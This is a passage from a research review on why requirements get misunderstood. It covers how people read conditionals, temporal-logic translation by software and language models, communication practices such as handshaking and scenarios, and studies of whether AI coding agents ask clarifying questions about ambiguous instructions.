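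The participants had no software to check their answers, and a simulator like FRET's would probably have exposed some of the errors. People explain formulas better than they write them, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to check one. But Siu and colleagues asked people to judge everything a specification allows, which is harder than explaining it.

### What "if" leaves open

A formula can be a wrong translation only if the English sentence has a definite meaning, and it is doubtful that conditional sentences do. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) showed 12 conditional sentences to 104 people who work with requirements, almost all in Germany and not native speakers of English. Four sentences described an automatic car door, four came from aerospace documents, and four used abstract names such as "event A".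 For each sentence, participants said what happens if the condition does not occur and, if it does occur, when the result follows.

In 51 per cent of the answers, people took the conditional sentence to leave open what happens when the condition is not met. In 46.9 per cent, they took it to mean that the result must not happen in that case. They were as divided over the example about a car door, which everyone understood, as over the examples about abstract events.

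The EARS requirement "When a picker presses the stop button, the robot shall stop" can be read as allowing the robot to stop for other reasons too, or as allowing it to stop only when a picker presses the button. According to Fischbach and colleagues, the inventors of EARS interpret conditionals in the second, stricter way. But the robot must also stop if its laser scanner fails. If both requirements are read strictly, they contradict each other whenever the scanner fails and nobody has pressed the button.

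Practitioners disagreed about timing too. Most took "while" to mean that two things happen together, but they read "when" in different ways. For one sentence with "when", 34 people thought the result came at the same time as the condition, 43 immediately after it, and 19 at some later point. EARS and FRETish both use "when" as a keyword with a fixed meaning, and a stakeholder who has not learned that meaning may read it differently. Fischbach and colleagues advise writing down what should happen when the condition is not met.

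### Leaving the translation to software

Software that turns English into logic also has to pick one of these readings. *ARSENAL* (Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues, 2014) presented an early system that joined the words of each component's name into a single term, parsed the sentence's grammar, and used hand-written rules to convert grammatical relations into logical ones. The system put G in front of the result unless the sentence contained a word such as "initialize".

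One of ARSENAL's test sentences comes from an infant incubator. It says that if the status of the lower desired temperature is invalid, the regulator must set a failure signal to true. ARSENAL translated this as G (status_invalid → failure), with the variable names shortened here. A regulator that always signals failure satisfies that formula, though about half of Fischbach's practitioners would probably say it breaks the English requirement. ARSENAL was also sensitive to word order. When the researchers changed "If A then B" to "B if A" in 40 sentences, without altering the meaning, it translated 65 per cent of them correctly.

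Language models are now the most common approach to translation and do better than earlier neural translators on shared test sets, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). Their accuracy depends heavily on the test. The system in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) scored 94.5 to 96.7 per cent on three academic test sets, whose formulas are short and use placeholder names. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference formula symbol for symbol. *LTLGuard* (2026) used small models that can run locally and accepted any formula logically equivalent to the reference. With its added checks and examples, the accuracy of one of the weaker models rose from 7.1 to 40.0 per cent.

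In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) used a harder and more realistic test, in which six models each translated 15 requirements from seven software documents five times. They judged the 450 formulas by hand, using their own reference formulas only as guides because a loosely worded requirement can have several correct translations. They concluded that general-purpose models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are becoming viable assistants for engineers who formalise requirements. Newer models would probably do better.

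Most tests, however, don't require a translator to work out what the terms in a requirement refer to. The 218,871 pairs of requirements and formulas in the collection behind *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) come with definitions of the terms the formulas use. *ReasonSTL* (2026) points out that most work in the field uses symbolic names and does not deal with measured signals, units or thresholds. A translator can therefore score well without deciding what "the water level" means in a tank with waves, the decision the pump engineers got wrong.

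### Matching an answer key

Even a perfect score would show only that the software interprets sentences the same way as whoever wrote the reference formulas. Greenman and colleagues found this problem with their own answer key. For the statement that the blue light "will turn on", they expected F blue, meaning that the light is on now or later. Some students wrote a formula in which the light is off at first and comes on later, which is at least as natural a reading of "turn on". The researchers classed 19 answers to their questions as reasonable readings that they had not intended, all of which an automatic comparison would have marked wrong.

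The opposite error, in which the test counts a wrong translation as right, is more serious because nobody sees it. Suppose an answer key treats every "if" as leaving open what happens when the condition is false. A translator that always matches the key will still contradict the interpretation in nearly half of the answers from Fischbach's practitioners. When a practitioner with that interpretation writes the requirement, the translation will be wrong even though it matches the key.

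A better model cannot remove this error by reading the sentence more carefully, because the missing information is not in the sentence. *Intent Formalization* (2026) and *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) both argue that only the user can confirm that a specification is correct. The 2025 paper proposes a formal language close enough to ordinary English for users to read. But Siu's participants judged no better when they had English text, so readable wording is unlikely to be enough.

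### From formulas back to behaviour

The simplest aid is to translate the formula back into plain words. Newcomb and Ochoa had the models explain which phrase of the requirement each part of a formula came from. They also suggest timeline drawings, but their experiment measured the models and not the people who would read the explanations. Translating back into English would expose a missing G, because the rule would then begin "At the first moment". It would not help with the red light example, because the wrong formula, put into plain words, sounds just like the original sentence.

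Example behaviours expose that mistake, as the table of runs did. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that generates examples from a formula. The researchers used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even for people with a background in logic, but their only evidence is their own experience.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tested whether working out examples for themselves helps people. Their 55 participants judged specifications in a game much like Siu's, but with only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. One group just answered. A second group first had to draw routes that supported their answer, and a third also learned whether each route obeyed the specification. The groups scored 62, 66 and 67 per cent respectively, and the differences were not significant. Drawing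 routes roughly doubled the time participants took. In the group that drew routes without feedback, 34 per cent of the routes broke the specification they were meant to illustrate.

One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and looked for ways it could get itself caught. That is the right way to check a specification, but few people seem to do it unprompted. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software should find the awkward cases and show them to people.

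Prasad, Austen and colleagues built a tool called PICK that does this, described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. A language model proposes several formal versions of a sentence. PICK finds behaviours on which the versions disagree and shows them two at a time, and the user accepts or rejects each one. PICK normally drops a version once it conflicts with two of the user's verdicts. For the red light, PICK could show a run in which the light goes on, off, on and then off for good. A user who rejects that run votes against the faulty formula without having to read it.

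The researchers tested PICK on text patterns, such as the format of a valid date, and on rules about who may open or edit a file. Fifty people chose from a list of candidate versions, and another 50 judged examples without seeing the list.

| Task | Correct when choosing from a list | Correct when judging examples |
|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 66% |
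| Variable names | 50% | 58% |
| Accounting files | 40% | 70% |
| Gradebook | 46% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 64% |

The difference was statistically significant for the first three tasks and for the accounting files. The dates task matters most for machine translation because every candidate was wrong, so the right answer was to reject them all. People who judged examples rejected them all far more often.

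Fifty people, who didn't need to know temporal logic, used PICK to find temporal logic formulas for three sentences, including the one about the red light. The candidates were formulas that trained people had written in Greenman's study and a later one. The novices ended up with the right formula 56 per cent of the time, compared with 43 and 44 per cent for the trained people. They did clearly better on the red-light sentence, but there was no significant difference on the other two. The comparison favours PICK, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices' candidates always included the right one.

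PICK is the best-supported of these aids, but the novices still got 44 per cent wrong. Those who succeeded typically judged 8 to 16 examples per sentence, so a project with 700 requirements would need 5,600 to 11,200 judgements. PICK also mainly tests differences between its candidates. If every candidate treats "if" the same way, nothing prompts it to test the other reading. Users also can't tell from an example that shows "bus signals on" whether a stop arm that has only begun to extend would count.

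Other researchers build the formula mainly from people's verdicts on behaviours rather than from an English sentence. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes this approach but leaves a study with human users for later. In *CEDAR* (2026), one of the researchers supplied all the human corrections, including eight for the rule "sleep at night" in the game Minecraft. The researchers warn that a mistaken correction can produce the wrong rule.

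### Whose goal is it?

In the studies by Siu, Hurley and Prasad, the experimenters supplied the goal as the rules of a game or a short description. Every question therefore had a correct answer, but the studies left out people who know what they want and have never fully stated it. Those people would have to approve a real specification.

A more telling experiment could use warehouse pickers. They would watch films of robots meeting people in aisles and mark each encounter as acceptable or not. Engineers would then write formal rules for the robots and plant realistic faults in some, such as a missing G or the wrong reading of "when". Three randomly assigned groups of pickers would check the rules, one by reading them in plain English, one by looking at software-chosen examples, and one by comparing pairs. The researchers would count how many faulty rules each group approved and how many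 sound ones it rejected, judged against the pickers' verdicts on the films.

If the pickers who saw examples rejected nearly all the faulty rules and few of the sound ones, the case for formal requirements would be much stronger, even for stakeholders who cannot read logic. If they approved a third of the faulty rules, formalising would mostly preserve the misunderstanding in a notation that fewer people can correct. The pickers should also judge the films again at the end, because some may have changed their minds about what is acceptable, making even a rule that matched their first verdicts exactly out of date.

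## Which communication practices reduce misunderstanding?

People check a formal rule only after someone has interpreted the original request. Other practices are meant to catch misunderstandings earlier, while the people who want the system are still discussing it with the people who will build it.

Suppose a hospital group is buying drones to carry medicines to village clinics. Its transport manager tells the developer that a drone with a low battery must "land somewhere safe". The developer asks whether any flat, open ground will do, and the manager says yes, as long as it's safe. The developer writes down "flat, open ground", and both consider the matter settled.

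They have missed four things. She meant that nobody on the ground should get hurt, while he was thinking of the drone, which tips over on slopes. She also took it for granted that a parcel of morphine must not end up where a child could open it. The flattest open ground on one route is a school field, which is full of children at break, and only the caretaker knows when break is. And nobody has thought about what the drone should do if it might only just reach the clinic, where a patient is waiting for the parcel.

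### Glossaries and recorded reasons

A shared glossary is meant for words that two groups understand differently. The team lists the words that have a special meaning on the project and agrees on a definition for each. *Quality Engineering for Agile and DevOps on the Cloud and Edge* (2023) advises keeping the list small and adding a "negative glossary" of words that nobody should use at a given level of description. If "safe" were on the negative list, the manager would have to say who or what she wanted to protect, and she and the developer would probably discover that they had understood the word differently. They still wouldn't learn about the school field, because a definition of "safe" wouldn't include the time of morning break.

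Glossaries also need upkeep. Glinz's *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (2025) contains the standard definitions for a professional exam. When he revised the first edition after nine years, he left only 42 of its 128 definitions unchanged and added 85. He still gives two meanings for "error" because practitioners use both.

The evidence that glossaries reduce misunderstanding is mostly indirect. *Do Research Software Engineers and Software Engineering Researchers Speak the Same Language?* (2025) describes a seminar where two groups matched their terms for the same practices and then moved quickly into technical discussion, but this is based on the participants' impressions. The domain map trial led to many corrected definitions but did not test whether they improved the software.

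One way to reduce misunderstanding is to write the reason for a requirement beside it. A developer who reads "The drone shall land on flat, open ground, so that it does not hurt anyone" can tell that a crowded field is unsuitable, even if it is flat. Reasons help most when the reader cannot ask the writer, as with the Mars lander's programmers, who never learned why they were not to use the early sensor readings. Someone has to write each reason and revise it when the purpose changes. The lander is also a single case, and nobody can be sure that a stated reason would have saved it.

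Fricker and Glinz's *Comparison of Requirements Hand-Off, Analysis, and Negotiation* measured how well a software architect understood a product manager's requirements document. The manager, who had more than 20 years' experience, had spent half a year collecting 51 requirements for a licence management system. His document had a glossary of 21 terms and linked the detailed requirements to the broader goals they served, and an experienced requirements engineer had made sure that it was of high quality. The manager went through it with the architect for an hour, and the architect asked two questions. Afterwards the architect rated his ability to build an acceptable product at 20 per cent, on a scale where 60 per cent was good enough.

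### Proposing a design for the customer to correct

Fricker and Glinz studied handshaking, a practice in which the developer answers the customer's requirements with a proposed design. The proposal names the requirements the design is meant to satisfy, and can also state the developer's assumptions, the effects on the customer and any rejected alternatives. The customer accepts the proposal or explains what is wrong with it, and both sides then revise their documents.

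The drone's developer might write, "When the battery runs low, the drone will land on the nearest flat, open ground. On the northern route this is the school field. We assume that nobody will be there." The manager would object at once, even without knowing when the school has its break. She might also remember the morphine when she pictured the drone on the field. If the proposal listed "the parcel does not arrive" as an effect, she might think of the waiting patient too.

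In the licence case, the architect spent 64 hours on a design and then two hours discussing it with the manager.

| Stage | Architect's hours | His rating of his ability to build an acceptable product | Share of product-feature requirements his design used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover meeting | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Working alone on a design | 64 | 55% | 31% |
| Discussing the design | 2 | 65% | 76% |
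| Writing up the agreement | 4 | 70% | 76% |

During the discussion, the manager added 35 requirements to his original 51. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, given the half year of preparation. He added the new requirements to explain why parts of the proposed design were not what he intended, which fits the fourth view, that people can judge a result more easily than they can describe it beforehand.

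This is a single case, and the architect was a student with six months' experience whose grade depended partly on his design. An experienced architect would probably have understood more at the handover. Fricker and Glinz did not compare the pair with a second one that spent the two hours only talking, and they measured understanding rather than a finished product.

Evidence from industry is broader but rests largely on people's own estimates. The method's developers introduced it at the engineering company ABB and at Danaher Motion Särö, which makes control equipment for automated guided vehicles. After ten projects, practitioners estimated that better requirements had cut the cost of defects by about 40 per cent. Of the five projects with comparable deadline records, four had negotiated proposals for at least two-thirds of their scope and missed their deadlines by 12 per cent or less. The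 fifth had negotiated proposals for only 13 per cent of its scope and missed its deadline by 57 per cent. The apparent link between handshaking and punctuality depends on this fifth project, which may have been late for other reasons.

Negotiating one proposal took between 3 and 50 person-days. The benefits also faded when teams became confident. By the fifth project in a row, teams were writing too few proposals, managers were reviewing them less carefully, and the misunderstandings came back. Outsiders, including experts in the field, often couldn't understand the requirements that a manager and a team had agreed on through handshaking. Much of the understanding seems to stay in the participants' heads, which is a weakness if somebody else has to maintain the system.

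### Scenarios and acceptance tests

Users and developers can also discuss particular situations instead of a general rule. They agree on what the system should do in each situation, and testers turn the answers into acceptance tests, which the finished system must pass before the buyer accepts it. Glinz calls this "specification by example" when the examples themselves specify the requirements.

The drone's developer could show people photographs of ten possible landing places, each with a time of day. The caretaker would reject the field at break time. An empty playground would satisfy the rule about people, but a picture of it might make the manager think of a child finding the morphine. A scenario in which the drone is three minutes from the clinic with four minutes of battery left would force a decision about the waiting patient. Scenarios could catch all four problems, but only if somebody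 thinks of the right ones and invites the caretaker.

The best support for using scenarios comes from the hallway trials of Woven by Toyota's delivery robot and from the PICK experiments. In both, people judged particular examples, which is slightly different from using scenarios in a project. Neither compared projects that used scenarios with projects that didn't.

In an ordinary software project studied by Bjarnason and Sharp (2017) in *The role of distances in requirements communication*, an experienced requirements analyst considered some requirements too obvious to mention. The newer developers did not build them, and the tester did not test for them. The omissions were discovered only during user acceptance testing, after the team had written the software. Agreeing on those tests at the start might have exposed the omissions sooner, although the analyst might also have thought these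 requirements too obvious to include in the tests.

Scenarios take up users' time, and a team may treat the agreed list of scenarios as complete. For example, a drone could pass tests at all ten photographed places and still land on a frozen pond.

### Listening to the interview again

In an interview, the analyst has to follow the customer, take notes and think of the next question, so they can easily miss an unclear remark. In *Interview Review*, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues had analysts record their interviews and listen to them again. A second person who had not been present also listened. Each stopped the recording at any unclear remark and wrote down the time, the words and the question they would have asked. To help them, they had a short list of prompts, such as whether the customer meant one thing or another, or what the purpose of something was. The analyst can then ask the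 customer these questions in a follow-up interview.

A reviewer of the drone conversation would probably stop at "as long as it's safe" and write "Safe for people or for the drone?" The morphine and the school field are harder to catch because nobody mentioned them, although asking what the drones carry might reveal the morphine.

The researchers tested the protocol on 42 students at two universities, half of whom played customers who wanted a mobile app. Analysts identified about five ambiguities on average during the interview and another five when they listened again. Outside reviewers identified between seven and eight. Of all the ambiguities, 68 per cent were found only in the reviews. Just 5 per cent were found by both the analyst's review and the outside reviewer's, so a second listener seems worthwhile.

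The reviews took about twice as long as the interviews, though many students did not record their times. The larger weakness is that nobody asked the customers the new questions. Some may have concerned real misunderstandings, but others may have been pointless, since people told to look for unclear remarks will find some. In Ferrari and colleagues' earlier interviews, the researchers themselves judged that such questions were usually useful, but nobody has shown that the extra questions from a review lead to better products.

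Analysts at one university found a much larger share of the ambiguities during the interview than analysts at the other. Spoletini and colleagues suggest that this was because their training had focused more on ambiguity. If they are right, training interviewers may reduce the amount of reviewing needed, but the two groups also differed in their level of study and in whether the exercise counted towards their marks.

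### Keeping users in contact with developers

A team can carry out all the practices described so far just once, near the start of a project. Two case studies of ordinary software projects show what happens to requirements afterwards.

For *Requirements are Slipping Through the Gaps*, Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell (2011) interviewed nine people at a company with about 5,000 employees that made embedded systems (software built into devices). One set of teams wrote the requirements and another built the software. When programming began, responsibility passed to people who had not worked on the requirements, and two interviewees said the requirements were then more or less forgotten. A leader of a requirements team said that developers often built something different unless he kept checking. Developers also changed requirements without telling the system testers, who then reported faults in software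 that worked as the developers intended.

People interviewed at one company thought that a detailed specification could make misunderstanding worse, because readers assumed it left nothing to discuss. Their view gives some reason to doubt that a more precise document can replace conversation. Seven other employees later agreed with most of the findings. However, one of the researchers had worked with the company, and the team had listed likely causes before the interviews.

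One interviewee thought some distance from developers was useful, because testers who compete with them look harder for faults. Sion and April's experiment is consistent with this, since an AI agent that had not written the code caught more of the planted faults. Testers may therefore need frequent contact with users but some independence from developers.

Bjarnason and Sharp measured distances within the team they studied, including metres between desks and differences in knowledge. The product owner, who represented the business, sat about 300 metres away in another building. Team members said they sometimes postponed a quick question and then forgot it, or asked a colleague who sat nearer. They then worked from information that might be wrong. In the drone project, this would mean a programmer asking a colleague at the next desk, instead of someone at the hospital, whether a playground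 counts as open ground.

The gap can be wider when a system learns from data. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024) maps 126 papers and describes too little collaboration, communication and shared knowledge between machine-learning engineers and end-users. Data scientists struggle to explain to clients what a performance measure means, and clients expect too much of the technology. People without technical training have difficulty expressing their needs.

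The review also found that 40 papers used established methods for gathering requirements, and 16 of these used interviews. Only three papers used established methods for validating requirements, and eight proposed new validation methods. Researchers seem to have paid much more attention to asking people what they want than to checking whether the answer was understood. These counts of papers do not measure how often this gap harms projects.

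The usual remedy is to give developers regular access to users. *A Never-Ending Story*, a 2025 essay, recommends having a customer on site, a practice from agile development, in which teams build software in short cycles. For the drone, a nurse and the caretaker could watch each trial version and say what bothers them. This practice is the most likely to bring out a wish nobody has formed yet, such as what to do about the waiting patient. It also takes the most time, because it keeps people away from their own work for months.

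Much of the evidence on this question is also opinion. When practitioners in *Towards Guidelines for Preventing Critical Requirements Engineering Problems* (2016) suggested remedies for poor communication with customers, four suggested more commitment from the customer, three an early feedback loop, and two regular meetings. Clarification workshops seem to have helped on the cancelled Project X, but that is a single case.

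More meetings between users and developers won't fix every communication failure. *Factors that Affect Software Systems Development Project Outcomes* (2021) repeats Gallivan and Keil's list of such failures. Users may be unable to put a problem into words, or may keep quiet because a complaint would be politically awkward. Their representative may not pass the problem on to developers, and developers who hear about it may do nothing.

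### Agreeing on words alone

The drone's manager and developer had a friendly conversation in which he asked a sensible question and she answered it, but they came away more confident without being better informed. If meetings often end like this, holding more of them could do harm, because people stop asking questions once they believe they agree.

According to *The Lack of Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements in Continuous Software Engineering* (2020), Glinz and Fricker divide shared understanding into explicit and implicit, and each of these into true and false. If two people both say "land somewhere safe" but mean different things by it, their shared understanding is explicit but false.

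Bjarnason and Sharp found milder examples in a team that communicated well. Everyone wanted the software to be easy to maintain, but for different reasons. The product owner, the analyst and the tester wanted the team to be able to respond quickly to business changes. The developers expected the system to be used for a long time, and most of them were on short contracts, so strangers would inherit their code. These reasons could favour different designs. The tester also said the software did exactly what the team had agreed, while the product owner and the analyst said "almost", which suggests that they did not all understand the agreement in the same way.

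People's confidence is therefore a poor test of whether a practice has worked. The architect in the licence case thought he was nearly ready to build the system when his design used less than a third of the requirements for product features. In *A Case Study of Building Shared Understanding of Non-Functional Requirements* (2022), staff at a remote software company said that asking questions helped but accepted that there might be no way to guarantee complete understanding.

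The objection is weaker against handshaking and scenarios because they make people respond to a consequence. The manager can endorse "safe" without thinking, but would find it much harder to endorse a drone coming down among schoolchildren. For the same reason, a glossary that gives a minimum distance from people would help more than one that defines "safe" as "without risk of harm", which would achieve very little. On present evidence, handshaking and scenarios look like the best use of a small team's time, though this judgment rests more on how they work than on any fair comparison.

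### Comparing the practices fairly

A fair trial would have to compare each practice with an equal amount of ordinary conversation. Researchers could recruit people who buy delivery drones, as well as nurses, caretakers and others who would have to live with them, and ask each person to judge 60 landing situations in private. They would then randomly assign development teams to four groups. One group would only talk to the stakeholders, another would write a glossary and record reasons, a third would propose designs, and a fourth would agree on scenarios not among the 60. Every team would get the same total hours, including preparation, because the architect's two-hour discussion depended on 64 hours of work.

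Each team would then program a simulated drone, and the researchers would count the situations in which the drone did something the stakeholders had rejected. Recording only whether a team's drone ever made a dangerous landing would be simpler but wasteful, because the researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 40 to 20 per cent in the share of teams with such a landing.

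Teams and stakeholders would also separately rate how well they understood each other. If both gave high ratings but the drone performed badly, they had probably agreed on the wording but understood it differently. A second experiment could test interview review. Half of the teams would ask the customer the reviewers' questions in a follow-up interview, and the other half would hold a follow-up interview of the same length without those questions.

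Finally, each team would pass its documents to a new team, which would have to adapt the drone to another town without ever having met the stakeholders. Glossaries and recorded reasons might do poorly in the first part of the trial but well in this one, because they are meant for readers who have nobody to ask.

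## Do AI agents notice when an instruction is unclear?

In more and more projects, an AI agent reads the requirements and either writes the software or carries out the task itself. The agent is then the only one who might ask what a sentence means.

There are good reasons to hope that agents will be better than people at noticing unclear instructions and asking about them. The computer scientists who misdefined "bearing" were not sailors, but a large language model is trained on texts about navigation, nursing and almost every other trade. It can also ask the user a question within seconds, without going through a contractor or walking to another building, and nobody has to fear looking ignorant.

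A model may do what the pump engineers did and settle on one reading of an instruction without noticing the other. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests. The agent pays the overdue ones, though the user might have wanted it to reject them or only report them. A person who is guessing will sometimes hesitate or look puzzled, but a finished payment looks the same whether or not the instruction was clear.

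### Told to ask, or free to choose

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers took 750 programming problems from two public collections and had OpenAI's GPT-4o make three unclear versions of each. One version left out the goal, one left out technical conditions such as the sort order, and one replaced an exact term with a vague one. Eleven coding agents then questioned a simulated user, who answered from a script. Over a whole conversation, the best agent, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95 per cent of the missing conditions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 82 per cent. The software around a model also matters, as two coding tools that both ran on GPT-5 recovered 75 and 40 per cent.

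The test made asking easy, however, because Li and colleagues told every agent to seek clarification. Every task was unclear, so the test could not show whether an agent would also question clear instructions. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o solved 89 per cent of the tasks after clarification and 9 per cent without it. Some drop is expected, because nobody can reliably write the right program for a task whose goal is missing. But without clarification, GPT-4o did no better on tasks with vague terms (7 per cent solved) than on tasks with missing goals (10 per cent).

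*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) left more of the decision to the model. Two doctoral students deleted one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. In each of up to six rounds, the model had to ask one question if it found an ambiguity and otherwise write the code. Tasks needed an average of 1.65 questions.

| Model | Questions asked per task | Correct programs, full description | Correct programs, details deleted but questions allowed |
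|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 48.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 47.5% | 27.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 52.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 35.0% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 50.0% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 43.8% | 29.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had done well when told to clarify, wrote code straight away on at least 71 per cent of these tasks. It asked fewer questions when allowed to reason at length first, averaging 0.24. When a description lacked one detail, the best model asked about it 30 per cent of the time, but when two were missing, the best model asked about both only 8 per cent of the time. Models were better at noticing a missing unit than a missing rule for breaking ties or ordering events.

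In the table, Claude asked the fewest questions but lost about as much accuracy as DeepSeek, which asked five times as many. Claude may have guessed well, or it may have seen the original problems in training, a possibility that Fang and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the lost accuracy had little to do with ambiguity. In one of their published failures, the description still specified that a stack held 100 cards at the start, but the model's program began with an empty stack. The model should not have needed to ask about the deleted sentence, which only guaranteed that the stack would never run out.

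### Asking the model whether a sentence is ambiguous

If models rarely ask on their own, a developer could have them check every requirement for ambiguity first. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried this as part of a larger study, *Clarity Is Not Assumed*. They made four unclear versions of each of 1,304 programming tasks: one with an ambiguous word, one with ambiguous grammar, one with an ambiguous phrase and one that was vague. They tested six models released between March 2023 and January 2025.

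The models found most of the ambiguities but also reported many that the researchers had not put there. Only about half of the requirements they called ambiguous were from the ambiguous set, roughly the same share as if they had called every requirement ambiguous, which Claude 3.5 nearly did. On one set of tasks, Claude 3.5 reported a problem in 98 per cent of the sentences with ambiguous grammar but pointed to the right phrase in only 25 per cent.

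Some of these false alarms may have been justified, because Yang and colleagues treated the original descriptions as clear after removing the sample inputs and outputs, which often resolve ambiguities in the text. Even so, a user who gets a warning about nearly every sentence will soon stop reading the warnings.

Unclear wording also lowered the share of programs that passed their tests, by 7 percentage points on average. GPT-4 lost about 30 points on two of the three sets of tasks, regardless of the kind of ambiguity, while most other models lost fewer than 10. A loss that large and uniform suggests that something besides ambiguity went wrong with GPT-4 on those two sets.

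### Ten attempts at the same wrong reading

Another method is to have a model write the program several times and compare the results. If the programs behave differently, the description probably left something open, and the model can ask about the difference. Yang and colleagues found some support for this. On one set of tasks, two programs that GPT-4 wrote for the same requirement disagreed on at least one test 14 per cent of the time when the requirement was clear and 28 per cent of the time when it was ambiguous.

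That average includes many tasks on which the attempts all agree. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, call it semantic collapse when a description has several reasonable readings but the model produces the same one every time. They call the collapse detrimental when that reading is wrong.

One of their tasks is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Suppose the list is 7, 9.5, "pear" and 4. The largest number is 9.5, but the largest whole number is 7. The table shows five invented attempts by each of two models.

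| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided model | 9.5 | 7 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 7 | It asks whether decimals count |
| Settled model | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | It delivers the program |

In the real task, the test writer wanted the largest whole number, but the models consistently returned the largest number, whether or not it was whole. The second row would look the same for a clear request as for an ambiguous one that the model misread.

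Comparing attempts measures how much a model's interpretation varies, but a model can interpret an ambiguous sentence the same way almost every time. Suppose each attempt independently has a probability q of taking the wrong reading. The probability that all k attempts take it is then qᵏ. With ten attempts, this is 0.6 per cent if q is 0.6, but 90 per cent if q is 0.99. The method therefore usually misses the ambiguity when the model takes the wrong reading almost every time. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it would take about 300 attempts per task to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a reading that turns up once in a hundred attempts. For 378 short tasks, this would have cost over $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten attempts.

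The study tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B with ten attempts per task. The attempts agreed on a wrong program for at least 10 per cent of the 378 tasks in their original versions, which researchers usually treat as clear. When the descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, the share was between 23 and 55 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of flaw. On a set of harder competition problems, the share was as high as 32 per cent with the original descriptions and did not rise when they were made less clear, so those failures probably came from the difficulty of the problems rather than the wording.

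Richter and Papadakis also let GPT-4.1-mini ask questions whenever its attempts differed, with a second model playing the user. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised the share of correct programs from 36 to 51 per cent, well short of the 76 per cent the model reached with the original descriptions. The model could ask only about differences between programs it had written. If two programs shared a misreading but treated an empty list differently, it would ask about the empty list and miss the misreading.

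Different models need not share a misreading, but on one set of tasks, disagreement between their programs was a poor sign that a requirement was ambiguous. Yang and colleagues found that the programs disagreed 51 per cent of the time when the requirement was clear and 57 per cent when it was ambiguous.

### Wishes that no question would reach

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, studied programs that satisfy everything the user stated. They removed details from 49 problems, gave the models the shortened descriptions and one test for each, and used hidden tests to check the deleted details. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the stated test 94 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 93 per cent. Averaged across problems, 54.5 per cent of Claude's passing programs and 63.5 per cent of GPT-4.1's failed at least one hidden test. With so few problems, the difference between the models could easily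 be due to chance. On 45 of the 47 problems that counted for Claude, either all of its passing programs failed a hidden test or none did, much as semantic collapse would predict.

Not all of these cases are misunderstandings by the model. One shortened description asked for a function that swaps upper and lower case and leaves other characters unchanged. The user also wanted text without any letters to be reversed, so that "1234" becomes "4321", but the description didn't say so. A careful human programmer would also have left "1234" alone, because the description said to. This is a requirement gap without ambiguity, since the description has only one meaning and the user wanted something else.

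When Haing and colleagues left out the requirement that a list of unique values be in ascending order, every passing program by both models got the order wrong, although it would have been natural to ask about it. When they left out the same requirement from a task about prime factors, every program got the order right, because the usual way of finding factors produces them in ascending order. The models could therefore meet the requirement without noticing that it was missing. The study did not measure whether they would have asked about it.

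### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that asked about every possible reading would be useless, so it needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose an instruction has two readings, and the agent gives the likelier one a probability p. If acting on the wrong one costs L, guessing has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. If a question costs c and the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

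(1 − p)L > c

The hospital's drone must "land somewhere safe". An agent writing its software thinks the manager probably means safe for people on the ground, but she might mean safe for the drone. A wrong guess would waste 300 minutes of work, and a question would take five minutes of her time. If the agent is 90 per cent confident, guessing would waste 30 minutes on average, so it should ask. If it is 99 per cent confident, guessing would waste only three minutes on average, so it should carry on. But if it has to choose a landing place during a flight, a wrong guess could injure a child, so even a 1 per cent doubt justifies a question.

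The agent must also choose what to ask. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, rate a question by its expected information gain, which is the amount of doubt about the user's goal that the answer should remove on average. The measure of doubt is entropy. For two readings, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The expected information gain is the entropy before the question, H, minus the average entropy after it, weighted by how likely each answer is. If the answer removes all uncertainty, the entropy after it is zero and the gain equals H.

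| Probability of the likelier reading | Expected information gain | Expected cost of guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 150 minutes |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 30 minutes |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 3 minutes |

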